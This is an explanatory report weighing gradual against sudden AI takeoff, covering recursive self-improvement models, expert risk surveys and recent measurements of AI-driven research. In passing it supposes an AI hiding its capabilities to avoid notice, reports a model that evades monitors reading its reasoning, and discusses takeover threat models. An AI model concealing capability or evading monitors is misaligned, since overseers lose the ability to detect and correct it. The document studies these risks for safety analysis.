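# Gradual AI progress or a sudden self-improvement takeoff: how the expected good and bad outcomes compare

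## The two scenarios and the terms used to compare them

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to AI that far exceeds people in almost every field. People who study AI disagree about how long it would last. Some expect a gradual takeoff, also called slow or soft, that lasts years or decades and produces many intermediate systems that people can use and study along the way. Others expect a sudden takeoff, also called fast or hard, in which a self-improving system goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in months, weeks or days. The difference matters because a society could do more to adjust to machines more capable than itself in ten years than in ten days. People disagree about how much that would change the odds of a good future.

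### What each scenario would look like

In the gradual scenario, AI spreads through the economy before it surpasses people. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises one version, modelled by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, counted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. During such a period, AI might first take over much of programming and office work. Companies would sell each new model, customers would run into its faults, and the companies would fix some of them in the next one. Rivals would bring out similar products, legislatures would pass laws, some of them poor, and automated laboratories and factories would come into use. By the time any system outperformed the best humans at everything, most people would know that an enormous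 change was under way.

In the sudden scenario, one company's AI system becomes good enough to do the company's own AI research while the world still looks fairly ordinary. The company runs many copies of the system, the copies find a better way to train AI, and the system trained that way finds a better one still. Outsiders notice little at this stage because the gains are all in software. Ajeya Cotra, who describes this view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says the visible change comes at the end. After some months of self-improvement, the resulting AI needs only months, weeks or days to develop technology that would have taken human scientists centuries. Any method for keeping the system safe has to exist before the process starts, because there is no time to try one, watch it fail and try another.

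This second scenario comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

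The process behind the argument is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces a better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is the rapidly accelerating growth in capability that this process might drive. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that doesn't refute the argument, which includes no timetable. The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but it doesn't settle how much better, or how long each round takes. Whether progress is gradual or sudden depends on those two quantities.

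Good also said the machine would be the last necessary invention only provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that later retellings often drop. Vernor Vinge quoted the condition in the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* but doubted that it would hold. He thought such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

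### Four properties that the labels run together

Writers tend to use "slow" and "fast" for whole pictures of the future, not just for speed. They usually picture a gradual takeoff as steady progress across an entire industry, whose products engineers more or less understand. They usually picture a sudden one as a leap inside a single project that even the project's own staff soon can't follow. Each picture combines assumptions about how fast progress is, how continuous it is, where it comes from and how well people understand it, and any of these can change without the others.

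Speed is calendar time and nothing more. Continuity is a matter of whether existing trends predict the next step. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats it as a measure of surprise. The history of technology has cases of both kinds, and the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares three:

- Guns began as worse weapons than crossbows and improved through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. The pace rose sharply during the industrial revolution, but progress never jumped.
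- Powered flight did jump. So few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession, and there is not much middle ground between flying and not flying.
- Nuclear weapons jumped because of physics. A chain reaction does not occur until every part of the design works, so a project with most of the parts has only some expensive metal.

AI attracts far too much effort for neglect to explain a jump. Anyone who expects one therefore needs a reason more like the nuclear one, a threshold above which self-improvement keeps going instead of petering out.

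Progress can be continuous and still very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, in a world that can measure this only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper about it in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Because the growth rate was the same in both years, a forecaster who had found the right measure could have predicted the second jump, though it would feel like an explosion to everyone else.

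Source refers to where the improvement comes from, which may be one system that works on itself or thousands of firms, laboratories and chip factories that build on one another's results. The sudden scenario usually involves a single system and the gradual one an industry, but an industry in which every firm employs AI researchers could in principle speed up as a whole.

Intelligibility means that people can follow what the systems do and why, and a slow takeoff does not guarantee it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expect neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain, to be much harder to understand and control than a system with a clear internal architecture. They add that this opacity might also stop the AI from redesigning itself quickly. The same opacity could then slow the takeoff and keep people from understanding the systems, even after living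 with them for twenty years.

This distinction matters because the arguments for preferring gradual progress do not all depend on the same property. For example, extra years help a legislature that needs time to pass a law, but they do much less for an engineer who cannot identify a system's goals, however slow progress is.

### How to define speed

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define the speed of takeoff as the time between the first near-human-level AI and an AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They call takeoff fast if this takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. They also allow a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work, and AI could reach the two endpoints at quite different times.

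The philosopher Nick Bostrom used different boundaries in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Bostrom would therefore call both a six-month and a three-year takeoff moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow.

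Both schemes have imprecise boundaries. Cotra points out that neither "human-level" nor "superintelligent" has a sharp meaning, and that people who expect human-level AI very soon often mean a mild version of it. Measuring from a weaker system makes the same course of events look slower. Cotra prefers to look at physical technology and ask how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI does all the intellectual work.

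Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known defender of the gradual view, avoids the problem by leaving AI's abilities out of the definition. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output now takes about 25 years to double, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano therefore claims that the world will go through a period of extraordinary but survivable growth before everything changes at once.

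History mostly fits the pattern. Kokotajlo checked past estimates of world output for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling over a period up to four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are thin. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first such break in about five thousand years, which is a reason for some scepticism, though the historical record may be a poor guide to a technology that replaces human thinking.

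A more serious problem is that output may be a poor measure of AI progress. The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. For example, suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year while the rest stays constant. Starting from 100, total output would be 103, 115, 163 and 355 over the next four years. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate.

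The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the sudden scenario, rejects the measure for a different reason. He mainly expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, so the statistics would never show the acceleration. Regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy while research continued, or an AI could hide how capable it had become to avoid attention. In either case, output would give no warning. The definition by ability is therefore better for comparing outcomes, and this report uses "gradual" and "sudden" in that sense except when discussing Christiano's test.

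### Why "slow" often means a few years

In this debate, "slow takeoff" usually means a change that takes years, rather than a lifetime as electrification did. Christiano expects the gap between AI that could produce 50% annual growth and AI that could produce 100% to be years "rather than months or decades". On the slow view that Cotra describes, the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. AI still improves AI, and growth still feeds on itself. This takes longer than in a sudden takeoff only because it depends on physical things such as chip plants and power stations as well as on software.

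A takeoff is called "slow" relative to a rival forecast of days or weeks. Most people on both sides accept that AI at or above human level would improve very quickly, but they disagree about what happens before that point. Gradualists expect weaker systems to have changed the world already. Other things being equal, a slow takeoff would also start sooner, because AI that speeds up research well before it reaches human level would make human-level AI arrive earlier.

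### Alignment, superintelligence and the distribution of power

Both scenarios end in superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, or people in general, want it to pursue. Those two groups may want different things, so a system perfectly aligned with a bad owner could still do great harm.

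A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor or system to dominate all others. Whether anyone gains one depends on the speed of AI progress. In Cotra's example, a country whose six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology can probably impose its will on everyone else. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff makes a multipolar outcome more likely, because developers would license copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. They do not claim that a slow takeoff is better overall.

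### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, under human direction. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it is the company's first public model to meet its own "High" threshold for self-improvement, meaning the capacity to help improve AI systems. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement with part of the laboratory's recent progress, in an interview that gave no figures for the size of the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models improved as much last year as they used to in two years. Published research is more modest.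 *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a model that edited some of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session began again from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, found systems that improve the way they produce their next updates in limited settings, but no proof of self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Models may also be getting harder to understand. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The gradual scenario should begin with a run of commercial models, each somewhat more capable than the last, but people would see the same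 pattern shortly before a sudden takeoff if self-improvement has a threshold that no system has yet crossed.

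## Ranking the scenarios by good and bad outcomes

Either scenario could end well or badly. The simplest way to compare them is to divide each scenario's probability of a good outcome by its probability of a bad one, and prefer the scenario with the higher good-to-bad ratio. If a good outcome is four times as likely as a bad one, the ratio is 4 to 1.

In a 2009 blog post, *2 Futures*, the AI researcher Abram Demski compared two futures much like these. In one, AI remains for a long time at a level that people can understand. In the other, the first AI able to improve itself soon surpasses that level and takes control of what happens next. He asked what the ratio of good to bad would be in each, and judged the slow future safer. Some AIs would still be hostile, but they would be about as capable as people, and other similarly capable AIs could help contain them. By the time AI became too powerful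 for that, developers would have had long practice at making it ethical. Very good outcomes were less likely in the slow future, but Demski thought the much smaller chance of very bad ones outweighed this.

Ratios alone can't support that last step, because whether a drop in danger outweighs a loss of opportunity depends on how good the good outcomes are and how bad the bad ones are. The post contains no figures and no rule for turning a ratio into a preference, so the rule above is a reconstruction of its reasoning. Four days later, *Risk Estimate* (2009) listed what one would have to estimate first: how computing power will grow, how intelligent AI would become on given hardware and how quickly, how likely it would be to turn against people given the goals that programmers might choose, and how well people could respond. Those four estimates together give only the bad half of the ratio,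 and the good half needs separate estimates.

### A worked example

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. It can rank the two scenarios differently than the ratio does, as the table shows. The table's figures are invented for illustration.

| | Value | Gradual scenario | Sudden scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 100 | 50% | 60% |
| Middling outcome | 10 | 40% | 10% |
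| Bad outcome | −b | 10% | 30% |
| Good-to-bad ratio | | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Expected value | | 54 − 0.1b | 61 − 0.3b |

The variable b is how bad the bad outcome is, in the same units as the other values. The expected value of the gradual scenario is 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × b, or 54 − 0.1b. The expected value of the sudden scenario is 61 − 0.3b. The two are equal when 0.2b = 7, or b = 35.

The ratio favours the gradual scenario whatever b is, because b doesn't appear in it. Expected value favours the gradual scenario only if b exceeds 35. If b is 20, the gradual scenario is worth 52 and the sudden one 55. If b is 100, so that the bad outcome is as far below zero as the good one is above it, the gradual scenario is worth 44 and the sudden one 31.

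Moving from the gradual scenario to the sudden one shifts 30 percentage points of probability away from the middling outcome. Ten of those points go to the good outcome, a gain of 90, and twenty go to the bad one, a loss of 10 + b. Since the loss is twice as likely as the gain, the sudden scenario has the higher expected value only if 10 + b is less than 45, half the gain. The threshold for b is therefore again 35.

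Most people who worry about extinction would set b well above 35, so in this example they would prefer the gradual scenario on either measure. But the threshold depends on the probabilities. If the sudden scenario were 75% good, 5% middling and 20% bad, its ratio would be 3.75 to 1, still worse than the gradual scenario's 5 to 1, but its expected value would be higher for any b below 215. Someone who thought extinction exactly as bad as a good future is good would then choose the sudden scenario, despite its worse ratio.

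### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio's most obvious omission is the size of the outcomes. It would be the same whether a bad outcome meant a decade of economic chaos or the death of everyone. Values enter the comparison only through expected value. For instance, someone who cares most about preventing suffering might choose a very large b, and someone who counts the people who die while waiting for better medicine would lower the value of the gradual scenario.

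The ratio also leaves out middling outcomes. A scenario with a 5% chance of a good outcome, a 1% chance of a bad one and a 94% chance of something in between has the same 5-to-1 ratio as a scenario with chances of 80%, 16% and 4%. The first will almost certainly change little, while good and bad outcomes are each 16 times as likely in the second.

The ranking can also depend on which outcomes count as bad. If an outcome were bad whenever it fell well short of what AI could have achieved, all the middling outcomes in the table would count as bad. The gradual scenario's ratio would then fall to 1 to 1, and the sudden scenario's would be 1.5 to 1, reversing the order without any change in the probabilities. Expected value doesn't require classifying outcomes as good or bad, but it does require a value for the middling outcome, and the result is sensitive to that value. If the middling outcome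 were worth 30 instead of 10, the threshold for b would fall from 35 to 5. If it were worth nothing, the threshold would rise to 50.

The probabilities are uncertain. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that the spread of risk estimates matters at least as much as the central estimate, because most models of an AI catastrophe multiply the probabilities of several steps that must all happen. Suppose there are two such steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, and we can't tell which. The risk of catastrophe is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. The average is 25%, but in three cases out of four the true risk is below 10%. Bates takes this as grounds for optimism, because we probably live in a low-risk world, but concedes that a pessimist could stress that if the risk is not low, it is likely to be very high.

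Averaging ratios can be misleading under this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the sudden scenario's figures in the table are the average of two equally likely cases, one with 85% good and 5% bad, the other with 35% good and 55% bad. The ratios are 17 to 1 and about 0.6 to 1, and their average is almost 9 to 1, which beats the gradual scenario's 5 to 1. Averaging the probabilities first gives 2 to 1. Expected value is 61 − 0.3b whether we average the probabilities first or calculate each case's expected value and average those. The difference between the cases still matters for expected value if people can learn which case they are in before they commit. With b at 100, the sudden scenario would be worth 81 in the safer case and −19 in the more dangerous one, compared with 44 for the gradual scenario.

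### Whether the sudden scenario is all or nothing

The sudden scenario has only 10% in the middle because many people expect it to end either very well or very badly. If one system passes everyone else within weeks, no rival can restrain it and nobody has time to correct its goals, so the outcome depends almost entirely on those goals. A system whose goals matched people's could cure diseases, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI. If its goals were wrong, people would permanently lose control. In a gradual takeoff, many companies and governments would each have partial control for years, which would probably lead to compromises and half-successes.

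*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, argues that several challenges besides alignment could determine how well the future goes. It disputes the common view that humanity permanently loses power if developers fail at alignment, and that aligned AI solves every other problem if they succeed. Whoever controls an aligned superintelligence might use it to seize power. AI research might produce new weapons, such as engineered diseases or swarms of drones. Societies would have to decide what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space. Some of these problems would arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only while no one has overwhelming power.

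Speed makes these challenges harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In this version of history, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Because people could not think and act ten times faster to keep up, it would be like living through a century of ordinary technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does not claim that such rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace.

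To apply the objection to the worked example, suppose that 10 of the sudden scenario's 60 percentage points of good outcomes become middling because people align the AI but handle the other challenges poorly. The sudden scenario would then be 50% good, 20% middling and 30% bad, and the gradual one would be better however mild the bad outcome was. But the gradual scenario faces the same challenges, and if it also lost 10 points this way, the threshold would return to 35. The objection therefore supports gradual progress only to the extent that more time helps people meet those challenges.

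### What experts have estimated

A real version of the table would need probabilities, and AI researchers are an obvious group to ask. The experts surveyed in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result for humanity at about one in three. Even if every other result were good, the ratio of good to bad outcomes would be no better than about 2 to 1.

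Researchers asked a similar question in surveys in 2016 and 2019. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, which the 2016 survey defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the options were extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), good, neutral, bad and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 survey's median answers as 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. That is roughly 3 to 1 in favour of good outcomes, although medians of separate answers can't strictly be added together.

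AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in the autumn of 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues:

- 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.
- The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The mean was 9%, down from 14% in 2022.
- 38% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.
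- 64% gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

These figures deserve only moderate weight. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and being an expert in AI does not make someone an expert forecaster. Answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about every occupation. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when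 the question came with examples of the odds of other unlikely events.

A bigger problem for comparing the two scenarios is that respondents to the outcome question had to assume only that such AI will exist at some point, and nothing about how quickly it then improves. In answer to other questions in the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance that it would be within thirty. But the researchers did not ask how good or bad the outcome would be if the change took two years or thirty.

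The overall probability of an extremely bad outcome doesn't show whether the risk depends on takeoff speed. As a rough illustration, suppose that probability is 9% and the probability of a very fast takeoff is 10%. The risk could be 9% at either speed, or it could be 5% in a slower takeoff and 45% in a very fast one, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 is also 9. The survey fits both possibilities equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask each respondent for the five probabilities twice, once for a gradual takeoff and once for a sudden one.

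### Is gradual progress safer at every point?

Without such a survey, the case for different odds rests on arguments about how each takeoff would unfold, most of which favour the gradual scenario. In that scenario, developers could experiment on weaker systems before any system could cause a global catastrophe, and engineers can reason more easily about a small change to a familiar system than about a large one. Outsiders would also have a better chance to notice a dangerous project and stop it, whereas the outcome of a sudden takeoff would depend on the competence of a single team. The technical problem of aligning AI is probably also easier in itself if AI improves gradually.

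None of these advantages is guaranteed. Experiments on an AI twice as capable as people are useful only if a far more capable AI is dangerous in similar ways. Outside control depends on how well the institutions exercising it work, and their record with other dangerous technologies is mixed. Small risks can also add up. If each of twenty successive generations of AI carried an independent 1% chance of irreversible disaster, the total risk would be about 18%, nearly twice the figure for the gradual scenario in the worked example.

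Familiarity with AI could make people more careful or less so. After an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, they might decide that AI, like nuclear power, obviously needs strict safety rules. But years of use without a catastrophe could just as easily make every warning sound alarmist, and a society that depended on AI for much of its work would find it hard to cut back. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, commissioned similar checks on its colliders. In both cases, people could identify the moment when the danger would begin. A gradual takeoff might have no such moment, so researchers might take each step without asking whether it was the dangerous one.

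The world would also change before superhuman AI arrived. Mass unemployment could cause political unrest, and policies designed today might be irrelevant by the time they were needed. Even if one project succeeded, the danger would remain, because there would be many AI projects and each new one could go wrong. A benevolent AI that respected human independence might not stop people from building a harmful AI or from tampering with its own goals.

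These objections weaken the case for the gradual scenario, but that scenario still seems more likely to end well, mainly because people could learn from earlier systems and the technical problem would probably be easier. It isn't unambiguously safer, though, and people would need competent institutions or luck to get much of the benefit.

### Slow progress and slowed progress

Even if outcomes are better in worlds where progress is slow, slowing progress might not improve them, because something else could cause both the slow progress and the better outcomes. If self-improvement has no threshold, AI will improve gradually, and it may also be easier to control, since no system will be much more capable than those people have already studied. If there is a threshold, the takeoff will be sudden whenever someone crosses it. A law that held back AI research for five years might then delay the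 takeoff without making it more gradual. The extra five years to prepare could be very valuable, but the delay alone would not give people the same odds of a good outcome as in the gradual scenario.

Demski raised this difficulty in the 2009 post *2 Futures*, which says that people mostly can't choose between the two futures, because recursive self-improvement either is a powerful possibility or isn't. The post also considers the argument that if a sudden takeoff is more likely when hardware runs ahead of software, the safest policy is to improve algorithms as fast as possible. Demski didn't find this convincing, because even with excellent algorithms, hardware might one day become just good enough to support rapid self-improvement.

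Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 34.7% chose somewhat or much slower progress, 26.9% the current speed, and 38.4% somewhat or much faster. These answers are about the near term, not the length of the takeoff, so a researcher could consistently want faster progress now and a gradual takeoff later. Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which would not be true if one company or country slowed down alone.

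## How AI that improves AI could turn gradual progress into a sudden rise

Self-improvement is the main reason to expect a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't guarantee one. AI that helps with AI research could make progress accelerate rapidly, raise it to a faster but steady pace, or produce a burst of gains that soon runs out. The result depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next and how long each round of improvement takes.

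In each round, an AI system does some of the work of AI research, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and interpreting the result. Its improved successor does more of the work in the next round, so the system after that arrives sooner or is a bigger improvement. People may do almost all of the work in the early rounds and almost none in the later ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) counts designing faster chips, making training more efficient, and changing a model's harness (the software through which it uses tools and carries out long tasks) as part of this work.

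### The growth equation

Many mathematical models of the loop start with some measure of AI capability, A, and suppose that its rate of growth depends on its current level:

rate of change of A = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r sets how strongly better AI speeds up further progress, and the shape of the growth depends on it:

- If r is 0, better AI makes no difference to the pace, and A rises in a straight line. Below 0, progress slows as A rises.
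- If r is between 0 and 1, better AI speeds up progress, but less than proportionally. With r at ½, A grows roughly with the square of time.
- If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. The graph of A then has a vertical asymptote, a date before which A passes every finite level.

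Mathematicians call such a date a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. People who use these models think the equation would stop fitting before that date, but that it might describe a very large rise first.

The table shows how much r matters. It assumes that the first doubling takes one year in each case.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
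| Time for the fifth doubling | 4 years | 1 year | 5 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 23 years | 1 year | 8 weeks |
| Total time for ten doublings | 75 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |

With r at 1.3, the asymptote comes after 5.3 years, about eight months after the tenth doubling, when A has grown about a thousandfold. This takeoff would look gradual at first, since the second doubling would still take almost ten months.

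### Crowding and harder ideas

To get a value for r, we need to know how research responds to more researchers and to past success. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of this in 1995, which Ord adapts:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding, since researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and spend time on coordination. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by 74%. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as A rises, because people find the easier ideas first. If β is 0.5, every doubling of A raises the effort needed for a further 1% improvement by 41%.

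With a fixed number of human researchers, A couldn't even keep growing exponentially in this model, because ideas would get harder to find while the number of people looking for them stayed the same. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the population had grown too. AI could change this by making the supply of researchers depend directly on the technology. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power provides. With computing power C, total labour is C × A. Putting that in place of L gives:

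rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is constant, everything in front of A is also constant, and we get the original growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, that is, when the gain from extra AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who get 1.74 times as much done after accounting for crowding. The next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work, so it takes 81% as long as the last one. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is 0.5. The doubled workforce then gets only 1.41 times as much done, while the next doubling needs twice as much work, so it takes 41% longer. Progress slows in this second case even though AI research is fully automated.

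Values of λ and β taken from human research are an unreliable guide to AI research, because a thousand copies of one AI might duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people with different training would, or might coordinate far better. Ord also points out that this model describes an explosion in efficiency, not intelligence. The same computing power runs more and more researchers, each only as clever as before. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and presumably would when that was the better use of its effort.

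### Why the time per round matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if AI got slightly better every second and put each gain to use at once. Real improvement comes in steps. Ord compares it to the howl of a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume steps up every tenth of a second. People may not notice steps that short, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

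Ord calls the length of one round of the loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether an asymptote is possible. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. For example, if A grows at a rate proportional to its own square, it reaches an asymptote in continuous time, but when every step takes the same time, its growth is only doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but has no asymptote.

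An asymptote therefore requires A to grow without limit as the rounds go on, and the generation times to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly. Their sum has no limit, so no rate of improvement per round would produce an asymptote. If the nth round instead takes 1 divided by n to the power 1.01, the sum is finite, and AI could reach an asymptote by improving by the same amount each round, or even by somewhat less each time.

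The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI does all the research needed to make computers faster, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on computers twice as fast, so they produce the second doubling in one year, the third in six months and the fourth in three months. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) add up to four years, so computing speed would double infinitely many times within four years.

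Suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a new chip takes at least that long to make. This limit isn't part of Solomonoff's example. Computer speed still doubles four times by year 3.75, making computers 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed doubles every three months, so growth is exponential, at 16-fold a year, with no asymptote. By year ten there have been 29 doublings, and computers are about 540 million times as fast as at the start.

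The floor, meaning the shortest time a round of improvement can take, matters more for comparing gradual and sudden takeoffs than the asymptote does. With a floor of one year, speed would settle into doubling every year, and a thousandfold rise would then take a decade. With a floor of one week, the same rise would take ten weeks. The length of a takeoff also depends on the number of rounds. If AI needed ten rounds to get from human level to far beyond it, they would have to average about five weeks or less for the takeoff to finish within a year.

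Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. An AI can redesign its own harness in seconds, but the gains will probably run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The more of an AI's research ability a loop improves, the longer the loop takes. To go from human level to far beyond it in days, a system would need some way around this, such as a method for making large and lasting changes to its own weights without a new training run. The self-editing model mentioned earlier did not achieve this, because its changes did not last.

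### The phases of an explosion

If generation time has a floor and capability has a ceiling, an explosion would go through several phases. Ord describes a plausible sequence:

1. Human researchers drive progress, which is exponential at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls. The growth rate itself rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. AI does all the research and the generation time stops falling. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
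4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Progress turns from gradual to sudden in the second phase, and how sudden the turn is depends on how far the generation time can fall. The ceiling in the last phase might lie well below the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what that chip could do. AI might also lack data on some subjects, or the first system in the loop might have flaws that its successors inherit. Two intelligence explosions could therefore stop at very different levels.

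None of this makes self-improvement safe. If automation made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would go through a decade of AI progress every year. That growth has no asymptote, but it would still be sudden by the definition used here if going from human level to superintelligence would otherwise have taken less than ten years. It would also widen the capability gap between the leading developer and a rival a few months behind.

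It would be hard to tell from early data which path the world was on. Ord imagines a capability measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In the standard equation, a rising growth rate means that r is above 1 and an asymptote is coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, there would never be an asymptote. Data from a limited period cannot prove or rule out an explosion, because growth could later speed up or slow down. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than growth rates alone.

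### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed study of AI improving AI in practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around fifteen people, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

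METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate it achieved between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, such as those with answers that a computer can check. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The main measurement uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released.

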